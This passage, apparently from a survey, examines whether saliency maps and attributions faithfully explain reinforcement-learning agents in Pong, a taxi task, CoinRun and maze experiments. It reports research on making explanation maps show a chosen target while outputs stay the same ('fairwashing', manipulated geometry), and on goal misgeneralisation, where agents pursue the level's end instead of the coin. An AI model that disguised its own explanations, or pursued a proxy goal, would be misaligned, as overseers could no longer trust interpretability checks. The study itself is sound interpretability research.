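Pong provides a clearer case of a reasonable saliency map suggesting a false explanation. In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) hid the opponent's paddle from a trained agent, which could then no longer catch the ball. The built-in opponent always follows the ball, so the agent had learned to use the opponent's paddle as a guide to the ball's height. The agent's saliency maps highlight the ball and both paddles, so a viewer would naturally assume that the agent follows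 the ball. The maps correctly highlight the opponent's paddle but cannot show what the agent uses it for.

Hiding a paddle also produces an unfamiliar picture, which might confuse an agent for other reasons. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) describe a version in which the opponent stays visible but stands still while the ball travels towards the agent, and performance drops there too. They made this change by overwriting values in the console's memory, and have built more than 224 such variations covering over 33 games.

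To check whether the variations were simply harder, Blüml and colleagues had about 130 people play 15 games and one variation of each. People's scores rose sharply in 11 games, while IMPALA, the image-based agent that coped best overall, lost more than half its performance in 10. A lower score alone does not show why an agent did worse, but a change aimed at one feature, such as the opponent's movement, narrows down the possible causes considerably.

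Atrey and colleagues' main conclusion is that saliency maps are "an exploratory tool" and not an explanatory one. This holds for claims about concepts and strategies. A map can suggest what to test, as it did with the Amidar score, and the test then provides the evidence. The conclusion is too broad if it also covers how an output responds to small pixel changes, because a gradient map does measure that.

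The experiments also do not show how often explanations based on saliency maps are false. Atrey and colleagues tested three hypotheses they had chosen while watching their own agents, and only the one about tunnels was already well known. They say that their choice of agent was arbitrary and that the method matters more than the particular results. They also warn that changing the game repeatedly would not work well with recurrent agents, which can remember what happened before the change.

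Later work has made the method more precise. *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (2026) tests claims that an agent would choose a certain action after an edit by running the policy on the edited state. The claim counts as true if and only if the policy chooses that action. If the edit creates an impossible state or changes several meaningful features at once, the result counts as inconclusive. *STACHE* (2025) uses exact search in games with a limited set of discrete states, so it finds which changes alter the agent's action without approximation. Neither approach needs gradients, but each answer holds only for the states examined.

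### A console with known workings

All these tests are limited because nobody has an independent account of how the agent's network reaches its decisions. Maier, Bayer and Krauss (2026), in *A Differentiable Atari VCS*, instead rebuilt the Atari 2600 console so that a program can compute gradients through it. Every instruction in the console is known, so a researcher can check an attribution against the console's actual mechanism.

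Maier and colleagues wrote two versions in different programming languages. Both produced exactly the same memory contents and pixels as the reference emulator on all 64 games tested.

The main obstacle is that a console works in whole steps. An instruction either jumps to another place in the program or doesn't, and a yes-or-no choice has no useful derivative. Maier and colleagues therefore compute each jump in two ways. The hard version is the real one. The soft version multiplies the length of the jump, δ, by a number between 0 and 1,

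g = 1/(1 + e^(−αz)),

where z is 1 if the condition for jumping holds and −1 if it does not, and α sets how sharp the switch is. The program then returns

soft + stop(hard − soft).

The stop function returns its input unchanged in the forward pass but has a derivative of zero, so the forward pass gives exactly the hard value while the backward pass uses the derivative of the soft value.

When the condition for a jump of 10 places holds, the program moves exactly 10 places whatever the value of α. But the derivative with respect to z is αg(1 − g)δ, which is about 2.1 for α = 2 and 0.15 for α = 6. Maier and colleagues call these surrogate gradients because they are not derivatives of what the machine really does. Their size depends on α, which has no effect on the game.

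To show what can be checked, Maier and colleagues ran the original Space Invaders program and measured how the joystick affects the screen. The ordinary gradient was zero everywhere, even though the joystick moves the player's cannon. The cannon's position is a whole number, so an infinitesimal change in the joystick signal does not move it. They replaced this step with one that blends neighbouring positions, and the whole gradient for "right" then fell on the cannon. They also computed the gradient in reverse, from a rightward movement of the cannon to the joystick, and got +35.7 for "right", −35.7 for "left" and 0 for "up" and "down". Both results match how the joystick is known to control the cannon.

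The same approach could score any attribution method on questions such as which byte of memory controls which pixels. It does not show why an agent acts as it does, because the gradients pass through the console, not the agent's network. Maier and colleagues say they are explaining the known machine rather than a policy, and they have not yet ranked attribution methods.

Joining the console to an agent could still help with the mismatch between pixels and objects. If r is a quantity in the game's memory, such as the ball's position, and f is the agent's output, the chain rule gives

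∂f/∂r = Σᵢ (∂f/∂xᵢ)(∂xᵢ/∂r).

The agent's saliency map is based on ∂f/∂xᵢ, and the console would supply ∂xᵢ/∂r, the change in each pixel as the ball moves. In the earlier example of the ball with two bright edge pixels, the sum is zero, which correctly shows that a small movement has no effect on the output. Maier and colleagues leave learned agents to future work. Even with such a tool, a researcher studying the Pong agent would learn only how the agent's output responds to small movements of the opponent's paddle. To find out what happens when the paddle stops following the ball, the researcher would still have to change the game.

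## Policies that act identically but have different gradients

The Pong agent that Delfosse and colleagues examined used the opponent's paddle to locate the ball. Another network could make the same moves by using the ball itself, as long as the opponent kept following the ball. The statistician Leo Breiman named this situation the Rashomon effect in 2001, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. *Rashomon in the Streets* (2025) describes it as the existence of multiple models that perform the same task about equally well but differ in other ways, including how much they depend on each input. If such networks also have different saliency maps, a map cannot be explaining only the behaviour, because the behaviour is the same.

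### A hundred taxi policies

Gross, Betten and Spieker (2025), in *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, looked for the effect in a small simulation where a taxi must pick up and deliver passengers without running out of fuel. At each step the network receives ten whole numbers instead of an image: the coordinates of the taxi, the passenger and the destination, the remaining fuel, whether the passenger is on board, the number of completed jobs, and a "done" flag. The taxi can drive in four directions, pick up a passenger or drop one off.

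Gross and colleagues used a model checker, a program that computes exact probabilities for everything that can happen in a system, to find an optimal policy for a taxi completing five jobs. They recorded the policy's action in every state and trained 100 networks to imitate it, each with a different random seed for its initial weights. A second tool then traced every state the taxi could reach under each network and the probability of every transition. This was necessary because new passengers appear at random, so a few journeys would not establish that two networks behave identically. If the results match, the two networks choose the same action in every state they can reach.

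The networks fell into ten groups, and those within a group behaved identically. The largest group contained 82 networks, all of which completed five jobs with certainty. For each of the 82, Gross and colleagues combined the gradients over all the recorded states and ranked the ten inputs by importance. They list only networks that share a ranking with at least one other. The list contains 21 networks and nine different rankings, so if it is complete, each of the other 61 networks had a unique ranking.

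The rankings differ less than one might conclude from these numbers. All 21 networks have the same five inputs at the top, and most of the variation is in the lower half of the rankings.

| Inputs ranked first to fifth | Networks | Different full rankings |
|---|---|---|
| done, x, fuel, y, passenger on board | 14 | 6 |
| done, fuel, x, y, passenger on board | 3 | 1 |
| done, fuel, y, x, passenger on board | 2 | 1 |
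| done, y, fuel, x, passenger on board | 2 | 1 |

A ranking also discards the size of the differences between scores, so a tiny change can swap two nearly tied inputs. The experiment therefore shows that the gradients differ, but not that they differ by much.

The "done" flag is at the top of every ranking, which is strange. It presumably marks the end of an episode, so it would have the same value whenever the taxi still has a move to make and could not help the taxi choose between moves.

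Gross and colleagues then required five of the matching policies to complete more jobs than they had trained for. With six jobs, their success probabilities ranged from 0.5 to 1, and with seven, from 0 to 1. With nine, they all failed. They conclude that the internal differences have practical consequences, but they did not test whether the gradient rankings predict which policies fail first. Checking whether the policies most sensitive to the job count failed soonest would be informative, because a sixth job forces the taxi to act when the job count is already five, which is where the task used to end.

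The experiment does not show how much the maps of image-based agents vary. The exact comparison was feasible because the full taxi model has only 72,064 states, far fewer than an Atari game has screens. Agents that learn from reward also gather their own experience, so they may differ more than networks that imitate one set of examples. The reason for the differences still applies to image-based agents, because it depends on how derivatives work rather than on the kind of input.

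### The same actions from different scores

In the taxi experiment, "identical" means that the networks chose the same actions. Their scores for those actions could still differ, so choosing the same actions places almost no constraint on their gradients. Black, Leino and Fredrikson (2021) proved this for two-class classifiers in *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions*, and their construction is easy to follow for an agent with two moves.

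Suppose an agent sees two pixels, x₁ and x₂, with brightness between 0 and 1, and should steer left when x₁ is above 0.5 and right when it is below. Its network computes a preference d, and the agent steers left if d is positive and right if it is negative. One suitable network computes d = x₁ − 0.5, whose gradient is (1, 0). Another computes d = x₂ + 1 when x₁ is above 0.5 and d = x₂ − 2 when it is below. The first expression is positive and the second is negative for any value of x₂, so both networks make the same moves. But the second network's gradient is (0, 1) everywhere except at the jump, so its saliency map is bright only at x₂, which has no influence on any move. A real network's output cannot jump, but it can rise steeply in a very narrow band around x₁ = 0.5.

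To measure how far ordinary training produces such differences, Black and colleagues also trained 200 image classifiers from different seeds on each of two datasets. They compared the classifiers' gradient maps using SSIM, the measure of structural similarity from the randomisation test. For images of clothing, maps of the same image from different networks had an average similarity of 0.25, while maps of different images from the same network averaged 0.50. The choice of network therefore affected the map more than the choice of image did. The opposite held for images of tissue samples, where similarity was 0.82 for the same image in different networks and 0.18 for different images in the same network.

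Maps can also be fairly stable across seeds. In *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks*, Re Depaolini and Hasson (2026) trained ten versions of each of six image networks to predict how authentic people would find a picture. Among the networks that predicted authenticity rather than just image quality, Grad-CAM maps were mostly consistent within an architecture but generally agreed weakly between architectures, even when accuracy was similar. The maps were stable within an architecture partly because all ten versions shared the same fixed convolutional layers and differed only in the small network on top.

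### The same probabilities from different logits

Two policies can have different maps even if they give every action the same probability. Let g(x) be any function of the image, and add it to every logit. The new probability of action a is

exp(z_a + g) / Σ_b exp(z_b + g) = exp(g) exp(z_a) / (exp(g) Σ_b exp(z_b)) = π(a|x),

because exp(g) cancels. But the gradient of each logit changes from ∇z_a to ∇z_a + ∇g. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, point out that since g is arbitrary, so is the map of a single logit.

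For example, let network A compute 2x₁ for "left" and 0 for "right". Network B adds g = 5x₂ to both outputs. The table compares the two networks at the observation (0.5, 0.4).

| Quantity | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Logits of left and right | 1 and 0 | 3 and 2 |
| Probability of left | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Gradient of the left logit | (2, 0) | (2, 5) |
| Gradient of left logit minus right logit | (2, 0) | (2, 0) |
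| Gradient of log-probability of left | (0.54, 0) | (0.54, 0) |

Network B's logit map is brightest at x₂, although x₂ never affects what the agent does. Adding g = −2x₁ instead would make the left logit's map completely black. Neither choice of g changes the log-probability gradient, because anything the logits share cancels out of it, as the horizon did in the driving example.

*A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrates the problem on VGG19, a large network that classifies photographs. After this kind of alteration, the heatmaps computed from logits highlighted the upper left corner for every class, while those computed from probabilities did not change.

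Logits can contain such a shared part even if nobody has tampered with the policy. A training loss that depends only on the action probabilities does not change when all the logits rise by the same amount, so its derivatives with respect to the logits sum to zero. In plain gradient descent, the updates to the output weights of the different actions therefore also sum to zero, and the average of those weights over the actions keeps its random initial value throughout training. The average logit thus depends partly on the random seed, and its gradient appears in the map of every individual logit, which is another reason to differentiate the difference between two logits. The value function does not have this problem, because training compares V(x) itself with the rewards.

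### The same outputs on every frame of the game

Two networks can have different gradients even if they produce identical outputs on every image the game can draw. This is because a gradient describes how the output responds to slight changes in an image, and the game may never draw the changed images.

Let x₁ and x₂ be the two halves of a lamp on the screen, which always have the same brightness. Consider the value functions

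V = 2x₁ + λ(x₂ − x₁),

where λ can be any number. The bracket is zero in every real frame, so all these functions give the same values throughout the game. Their gradients are (2 − λ, λ), which is (2, 0) for λ = 0, (0, 2) for λ = 2 and (−98, 100) for λ = 100. The two derivatives always add up to 2, the effect of brightening the whole lamp, because the game can make that change. How the output responds when only one half brightens is left open. Similarly, a pixel that is black in every frame can have any derivative at all. The taxi's "done" flag may be an input of this kind, and so were the fixed coordinates of the no-fly zone in the flight simulation.

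Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020) proved a general version in *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent*. If each data point has D inputs but the data can vary in only d independent ways, then for any classifier and any target map there is another classifier that agrees with the first on all the data and has a gradient close to the target. With suitably scaled maps, the mean squared difference between the gradient and the target is at most d/D. An Atari observation has 28,224 inputs, so if the game could vary it in only 50 independent ways, the bound would be about 0.002.

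Anders and colleagues also trained image classifiers to have gradient maps in the shape of the number 42, which changed accuracy by only about 0.2%. They did this deliberately, but they argue that ordinary training leaves the same components undetermined, so these are essentially random and appear as noise in the map. To fix this, they keep only the part of the gradient along directions in which the data vary. In the lamp example, this turns all the gradients above into (1, 1). Estimating these directions for photographs takes a lot of computation, but a game program can produce some of them by moving an object slightly and redrawing the screen.

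Even if a pixel takes every available brightness, two functions can agree at all of them and still have different gradients, because brightness comes in discrete steps. With 256 levels between 0 and 1, the function 0.01 sin(255πx) is zero at every level, but its slope there is about 8 or −8. Adding it to V changes none of the values the agent computes in play, yet it can dominate the map. Srinivas and Fleuret use a similar small, rapid wave to show that log-probability gradients can also change greatly while the outputs hardly change. Training is unlikely to produce such a regular wave, but the example shows that agreement on real frames does not limit the gradient.

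The disagreement disappears only if two networks give the same output for every possible input, including images that the game cannot draw. Kim (2026) explains in *Same Function, Different Gradients* that the gradients with respect to the weights may then differ, but the gradients with respect to the input must be identical because they depend only on the function. Sarpong and Commey list this property of an attribution method as implementation invariance.

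### Shifted and altered images

In *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017) tested whether saliency maps stay the same under a change that doesn't affect the network's output. They subtracted 1 from every pixel of a handwritten digit and adjusted the first layer's constant terms to compensate. As a simplified example, suppose one network computes 2x from a pixel's brightness x, and another computes 2x′ + 2 from the shifted brightness x′ = x − 1. For a white pixel (x = 1, x′ = 0), both outputs and both gradients are 2. But the gradient multiplied by the input, a common measure of contribution, is 2 in the first network and 0 in the second.

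Plain gradients and guided backpropagation passed the test. The gradient multiplied by the input, integrated gradients with a baseline of zero, and a form of layer-wise relevance propagation failed. This difference matters when comparing agents, because some programs scale brightness from 0 to 1 and others centre it on zero. A plain gradient map is unaffected by the shift but does change with the scale.

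Plain gradients are more vulnerable to small changes in a single image. In *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017) altered 512 photographs so slightly that people could hardly see the difference. The classifier's labels stayed the same, but the highlighted areas in the maps moved, in one example from a truck to a cloud above it. Even random noise of the same size left less than 30% of the 1,000 most salient pixels in the top 1,000, although the maps' overall shape changed much less.

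Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, went further and chose the map in advance. They altered a picture of a dog, for instance, until its map matched that of a cat, while the network's output stayed almost constant. They trace the weakness to the sharp bends that rectifiers create in the network's function. A function of two pixels shows the effect:

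V = max(2x₁, 2x₂).

At (0.50, 0.49), V is 1 and the gradient is (2, 0). At (0.50, 0.51), V is 1.02 and the gradient is (0, 2). The saliency moves entirely from the first pixel to the second, although V barely changes. Dombrowski and colleagues largely recovered the original maps by replacing the rectifiers with smooth curves when computing the gradient, and SmoothGrad had a similar effect.

These experiments used image classifiers, and games do not normally produce frames designed to mislead. But successive frames differ slightly, so a highlight can jump from one object to another without any important change in the agent's decision. Adding a little noise to a frame and checking whether the highlight persists helps guard against reading too much into a single saliency map.

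### Claims about a network and claims about a task

Ghorbani and colleagues do not conclude that saliency maps are wrong. Each map, before and after the alteration, correctly gives the network's sensitivity at its own image. Likewise, a gradient map describes one network's function, so networks with different functions should have different maps, however similarly they behave. The randomisation test of Adebayo and colleagues even requires a map to change when the network's weights are randomised.

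This supports the map as a measurement, but a correct derivative can still be irrelevant to the agent's behaviour. Network B's logit is sensitive to x₂, but the policy does not depend on x₂. A lamp value with λ = 100 would respond strongly to half a lamp, which the game never shows. Differentiating the difference between two logits solves the first problem. Solving the second requires checking the response to changes that can occur in the game.

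One map is enough to support a claim such as "in this frame, slightly brightening these pixels would raise this network's probability of steering left". A claim about what agents usually depend on when trained in a certain way requires maps from networks trained with several seeds. The individual results should be reported, for example by counting how many of ten networks have enemies more salient than the background. If the claim extends to other architectures, the sample must include them.

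Black and colleagues found that averaging the maps of several networks makes the results more consistent. In the lamp example, averaging (2, 0) and (0, 2) gives (1, 1), which removes the arbitrary part. But if half the Pong agents used the ball and the other half used the opponent's paddle, the average map would highlight both and describe none of the agents correctly. The average should therefore not replace the individual maps.

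Saliency maps cannot establish which inputs a task requires, however many networks are mapped. All 21 of the listed taxi networks were most sensitive to the "done" flag, but networks trained on the same examples can all depend on an input that the task doesn't require. To find out whether the task requires an input, a researcher has to remove it and train new networks. If the new networks still complete all five jobs, the task doesn't require that input.

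## CoinRun: attributions tested by removing what they point to

Removing an input can show whether a task requires it, and removal can also test what a particular trained network relies on. In *Understanding RL Vision*, Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) studied an agent that plays CoinRun, a platform game in which a character runs from left to right past buzzsaws and moving enemies to reach a coin at the end of the level. They computed attributions for features inside the network instead of for pixels. Then they edited the network to stop it using certain features, and counted the agent's failures by type.

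The agent saw only one 64-by-64-pixel colour frame at a time, so the game showed the character's horizontal and vertical speed as two grey squares in the top left corner. The coin is the only reward, so V(x) is roughly the probability that the agent will complete the level, slightly reduced for delay.

### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients, the method applied earlier to the two-pixel agent, comes from Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), who introduced it in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* to deal with saturation. For an input x and a baseline x′, the contribution of input i is

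IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ(x′ + t(x − x′)) dt,

where t runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the actual input. The contributions add up to f(x) − f(x′), a property called completeness.

Sundararajan and colleagues illustrate the advantage with a function of one variable,

f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x).

The output rises from 0 to 1 between x = 0 and x = 1, then stays at 1. The gradient at x = 2 is therefore 0, although the output is 1 higher than at x = 0. From a baseline of x = 0 to x = 2, the slope is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second, so the average slope is 0.5. The integrated gradient is 2 × 0.5 = 1, which equals the whole change in the output.

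In practice, a program averages the gradient at evenly spaced points. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the total within 5% of the correct value, and they advise checking the total. Hilton and colleagues used ten points. In the example, ten points give 0.8 and a hundred give 0.98, if the slope at the bend counts as zero.

The result also depends on the baseline. With a baseline of 1.5, the input x = 2 gets a contribution of 0, because the output is the same at both points. The baseline is meant to represent the absence of the input's content. For photographs, Sundararajan and colleagues suggest a black image, which shows no objects and gives a classifier output close to zero. But *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) points out that a pixel that is already black then has xᵢ − x′ᵢ = 0, so it gets an attribution of 0 even if it belongs to the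 object that determined the output.

Sarpong and Commey add that the straight line from a black image passes through images unlike any in the training data, where nothing constrains the gradients. *FRInGe* (2026) describes one remedy, which is to average the results over many baselines drawn from the data.

Even with an agreed baseline, there can be more than one reasonable way to divide the credit. For the function min(x₁, x₂), with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3), integrated gradients gives all the credit to x₁, because x₁ is the smaller value all along the line from baseline to input. Another method, which switches the inputs from baseline to actual value one at a time and averages over both orders, gives each input half the credit. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring either answer is somewhat subjective. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients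 Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) reports that other researchers have found counterexamples to the original claims that integrated gradients is unique, and proves new sets of conditions that only integrated gradients satisfies.

### From hidden channels to objects

Hilton and colleagues split the network at a hidden layer. If A(x) is the list of activations in that layer and F is the rest of the network, then V(x) = F(A(x)). Each activation aₖ receives the attribution

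aₖ ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂aₖ(ta) dt,

where a is the whole list. The baseline here is a layer in which every activation is zero, instead of a black image. Its value, F(0), was of the same order as the average value in play, so a positive attribution roughly means that a feature makes success look likelier than usual.

Hilton and colleagues chose the third of the network's five convolutional layers because they found the others much harder to interpret. The layer has 32 channels, each of which records how strongly one filter responds at every position. That gives 32 attributions per position, too many to show in one picture, so they reduced them with non-negative matrix factorisation. This method finds a few fixed patterns across the channels that approximately reproduce the data when added together in varying amounts. With three channels, for example, the patterns might be (1, 0, 0.2) and (0, 1, 0). A position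 with attributions (3, 2, 0.6) is then three times the first pattern plus two times the second, so two numbers replace three.

The method cannot handle negative numbers, so the researchers separated the positive and negative attributions before applying it to a few thousand frames. Most of the resulting patterns were close to a single channel, so the procedure mainly picked out the channels that were most important for V.

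Hilton and colleagues labelled each pattern by hand after looking at the patches of game image where it was strongest. With four patterns, the labels were "buzzsaw obstacle", "coin", "enemy moving left" and "agent or enemy moving right". The final display overlays each pattern on the frame in its own colour, with separate pictures for positive and negative attribution.

This display addresses a weakness of pixel maps, which mark a place but leave the viewer to guess what the network detected there. However, the labels are interpretations, and "coin" is accurate only in some parts of the screen. The coin feature also responded strongly to the speed square in the top left corner when the character was running right at full speed.

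### Diagnosing failures

The attributions suggested that the network predicts success from recognisable objects, with coins usually raising V and enemies usually lowering it. Hilton and colleagues used the display to study the rare levels the agent failed. In one, a moving enemy briefly hid a buzzsaw while the character was in mid-air, and the buzzsaw reappeared too late to avoid. The network has no memory, so a hidden hazard has no effect on its next action. In another level, the agent pressed "down" to delay a jump and stepped off a box onto an enemy.

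They also searched for moments when events turned out much better or worse than V had predicted. In one case, V rose from 95% to 98% for a single step, and the display showed the coin feature responding to a curved yellow-brown shape in the background. In another, V fell from 94% to 85% because the buzzsaw feature responded to the crouching character. Both errors were too brief to affect the agent's behaviour.

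These explanations are plausible and specific, but Hilton and colleagues picked the examples by hand. They do not report painting over the yellow-brown shape to see whether V returned to 95%.

### Blinding the network to a feature

The edit provides much stronger evidence. Let v be the pattern for one feature, written as a list of 32 numbers. Hilton and colleagues multiplied the weights of the next layer by the matrix

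P = I − vvᵀ/‖v‖²,

where I is the identity matrix, which leaves a list unchanged. P removes the part of the activations that lies along v and keeps the rest. With two channels and v = (1, 0), it turns the activations (3, 2) into (0, 2). Because most patterns were close to a single channel, the edit nearly amounts to disconnecting that channel from everything above it.

If the labels are right, blinding the network to buzzsaws should cause collisions with buzzsaws and little else. Hilton and colleagues tested each version on 10,000 levels and recorded what the character hit when it failed. They also ran the original network in a game with invisible buzzsaws.

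| Version | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Several or other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% | 0.08% |
| Blinded to buzzsaws | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% | 0.05% |
| Blinded to enemies moving left | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% | 0.07% |
| Original, with invisible buzzsaws | 32.20% | 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.05% |

Blinding the agent to buzzsaws raised buzzsaw failures by a factor of about 34, while other kinds of failure did not increase. This shows that not just any damage to the network would have had the same effect. Blinding it to enemies moving left raised failures caused by those enemies by a factor of about 29. Failures caused by enemies moving right also rose, from about 12 levels to 97, possibly because enemies can change direction, as Hilton and colleagues point out. Their statement that the edits had no measurable effect on the agent's other abilities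 therefore holds only if avoiding enemies moving in either direction counts as a single ability.

In the last row, making buzzsaws invisible added 31.8 percentage points of failures, while the edit added 12.4, or 39% of that. Repeating the edit with further patterns did not raise this share beyond about 50% without harming the network's other abilities. The network must therefore also detect buzzsaws in ways that the attributions missed.

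The experiment confirms that these two features affect how the agent plays. It does not test whether the attribution in any particular frame has the correct size or sign. Hilton and colleagues did not remove the coin feature, so they did not test whether the agent uses it to find the coin.

### Readable features and varied levels

A program generates each CoinRun level at random, and Hilton and colleagues came to think their method depended on this randomness. According to their diversity hypothesis, a network usually develops readable features for the kinds of thing that vary enough in its training data, and only for those. CoinRun varies the layout of objects but not their appearance or the rules of the game. This would explain why only the layer that locates objects was readable.

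They tested the hypothesis with seven different numbers of training levels, training two networks for each. For eight features per network, two researchers then judged whether the feature consistently marked the same kind of object and whether its attribution made sense. The table shows the average results for each number of levels.

| Training levels | Unseen levels completed | Features judged readable |
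|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 20% |
| 300 | 67% | 13% |
| 1,000 | 74% | 14% |
| 3,000 | 90% | 35% |
| 10,000 | 97% | 68% |
| 30,000 | 99% | 85% |
| 100,000 | 99% | 84% |

All the networks completed more than 99% of their training levels, so the difference did not show in those scores. The trend is clear, but the ratings are rough. For one network trained on 100 levels, one researcher judged 52.5% of the features readable and the other judged 8.75% readable. The raters could sometimes guess how many levels a network had trained on, and they stopped rating once they thought the trend was clear. Hilton and colleagues call the hypothesis "highly unproven".

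The ratings also partly measure whether a network plays in a way that people consider sensible. Raters marked a feature down if it gave weight to background objects, which should not matter in the game. But the networks trained on 100 levels may have used the background, since their value estimates rose smoothly towards the end of each level, as if they had memorised how many steps remained. An attribution map that correctly showed this reliance on the background would count as unreadable.

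### Sonic: the timer and the clouds

*Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning* (Song, Jiang and colleagues, 2019) found signs of the same kind of memorisation in the game Sonic the Hedgehog. The agents trained on 47 levels, with rewards for moving horizontally, and then played 11 unseen ones. Maps made with the blurring method of Greydanus and colleagues highlighted the timer and scoreboard in the top left corner, as well as clouds and background textures. The timer may be highlighted because the game is deterministic, so the time indicates how far the agent has got on a familiar route. The background may be highlighted because it moves backwards as the character advances.

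In one of two tests that removed parts of the picture, Song and colleagues trained agents that could see only the scoreboard. These agents still reached a reward of 5,000 on the training levels, the same target as for the ordinary agents. The scoreboard therefore contains enough information to memorise those levels, but this does not show that an agent that sees the whole screen uses it.

The other test is more informative. When Song and colleagues covered the scoreboard with a black rectangle throughout training, the average reward on unseen levels rose from 1,052 to 1,141 for one network design and from 1,130 to 1,250 for another. The standard deviation between training runs was 40. Hiding the scoreboard should have made little difference if the ordinary agents had learned to ignore it, so the improvement suggests that they relied on it and that this harmed them in levels where a given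 time no longer corresponded to the same place.

Covering the scoreboard for an agent already trained with it would have measured that agent's reliance on it more directly, although the black rectangle would have been unfamiliar to the agent. Song and colleagues don't report removing the clouds and textures in Sonic, so the claim that those matter rests on the saliency maps and on reasoning about movement.

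### Moving the coin

Training on varied levels keeps an agent from memorising the features that vary, but not those that stay the same. In ordinary CoinRun, every generated level has the coin at the right-hand end, next to a wall. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on 100,000 such levels and then placed the coin at random. The agents still avoided obstacles competently but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but pursues something other than what its training rewarded.

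Counting coins is not enough to detect the problem, because an agent running to the right often hits the coin by accident. In *CoinRun*, a paper that promotes their own training method, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) tested an ordinary agent on 50,000 levels with moved coins. The agent collected the coin in 59.13% of them, compared with 55.50% for a simple program that only ran and jumped to the right at random. The agent's small lead could come from its skill at avoiding hazards. They also saw the agent jump repeatedly against the right-hand wall with the coin in view behind it.

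Langosco and colleagues compared their trained agent with one that could not see the coin. The trained agent missed the coin less often, so the coin may have attracted it slightly.

They also made saliency maps from the plain gradient of V. They averaged the derivatives over the three colour channels, divided each map by its largest absolute value and blurred it. The end wall had large values, but the coin, enemies and buzzsaws had them only occasionally. They relied on absolute values because the signs were hard to interpret, with buzzsaws sometimes appearing to raise V. From the maps alone, they concluded only that the wall seemed more important than the coin, and that the coin might still matter somewhat.

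Hilton and colleagues had already suggested why attributions might have unexpected signs. Suppose V should rise by 2 percentage points when the end of the level comes into view. The coin and the wall always appear there together, so training cannot determine how much of the rise each should cause. The table shows two ways of splitting the rise that they mention and adds a third in which the coin has no effect.

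| Effect of coin and wall on V | Both visible, as in training | Coin alone | Wall alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 and +1 | +2 | +1 | +1 |
| +3 and −1 | +2 | +3 | −1 |
| 0 and +2 | +2 | 0 | +2 |

All three networks make the same predictions in training, as in the lamp example, where the two halves always had the same brightness. A faithful attribution method can show which division a network has learned, but we can measure it directly by separating the two objects. Langosco and colleagues compared the average value V that their network assigned to 950 images from different stages of a level, with and without a visible coin. The coin made no significant difference at any stage, whereas V was much higher at the end of the level, so their network resembled the one in the last row.

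Even a correct account of V does not show what the agent pursues, because a separate policy head chooses the actions. Langosco and colleagues demonstrated this by letting the agent pass through the end wall. V was highest just before the wall, so an agent that sought high values would have stopped there. The agent reached the wall in 114 cases, and each time it went through and kept moving right. The value head had learned to favour the wall and the policy head had learned to move right, but neither had learned to favour the coin.

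A highlighted coin in an ordinary level fits several explanations. The policy might head for coins, it might use the coin as a sign that the level is about to end, or only the value estimate might respond to the coin. These explanations predict different routes only if the coin is moved from the end of the level, so moving it tests which one is right. The agent that Hilton and colleagues studied had an interpretable coin feature with positive attribution to V, yet it runs past a moved coin.

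The test does not explain why the agent passes the coin. The agent might fail to recognise a coin away from the wall, or it might detect the coin without the policy responding. Moving the coin also does not show what the agent pursues instead, which is why the permeable wall was necessary.

Experiments that changed the training levels support the explanation that the coin's fixed position caused the problem. Placing the coin randomly in 2% of training levels greatly improved the agents' behaviour. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a replication in which agents trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level coped with coins in any position.

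### Editing and moving the goal in a maze

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) combined the two kinds of test on another of Langosco and colleagues' agents. This agent had learned to find cheese in mazes where the cheese was always near the top right corner. In new mazes, it sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner.

Mini and colleagues inspected activations and found 11 channels, out of 128 in one layer, that tracked the position of the cheese. They replaced those channels' activations with ones recorded in a different maze. In 40% of 200 mazes, this changed the most likely action at the point where the routes to the cheese and the corner diverged, if the cheese was somewhere else in the other maze. If the cheese was in the same place, the action changed in only 11% of mazes. The channels therefore affect the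 agent's choice mainly, but not only, through the position of the cheese.

Mini and colleagues could also redirect the agent, though not reliably, by raising one activation out of 32,768 at the position where they wanted it to go. They measured success by the average probability of each step along the route. In small mazes without cheese, this was 0.647 when they changed one channel and 0.695 when they changed all 11. Putting real cheese at the target worked better, so the network must have other ways of tracking it. The buzzsaw edit had a similar gap. The network clearly represents the cheese and uses that information, yet the agent often goes elsewhere. Finding an object's representation therefore does not establish that the agent will reliably pursue the object.

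*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) uses behaviour alone to measure which objects agents pursue. Brown and Young trained agents to reach an object of a particular colour and shape in a maze, and trained some of them on a different target in a second stage. They then put two objects in each test maze and recorded which one the agent reached first, over 100 episodes for each of 276 pairs. A single score per object correctly predicted the agent's more frequent choice in about 90% of the pairs not used to calculate the scores, so the preferences were largely consistent.

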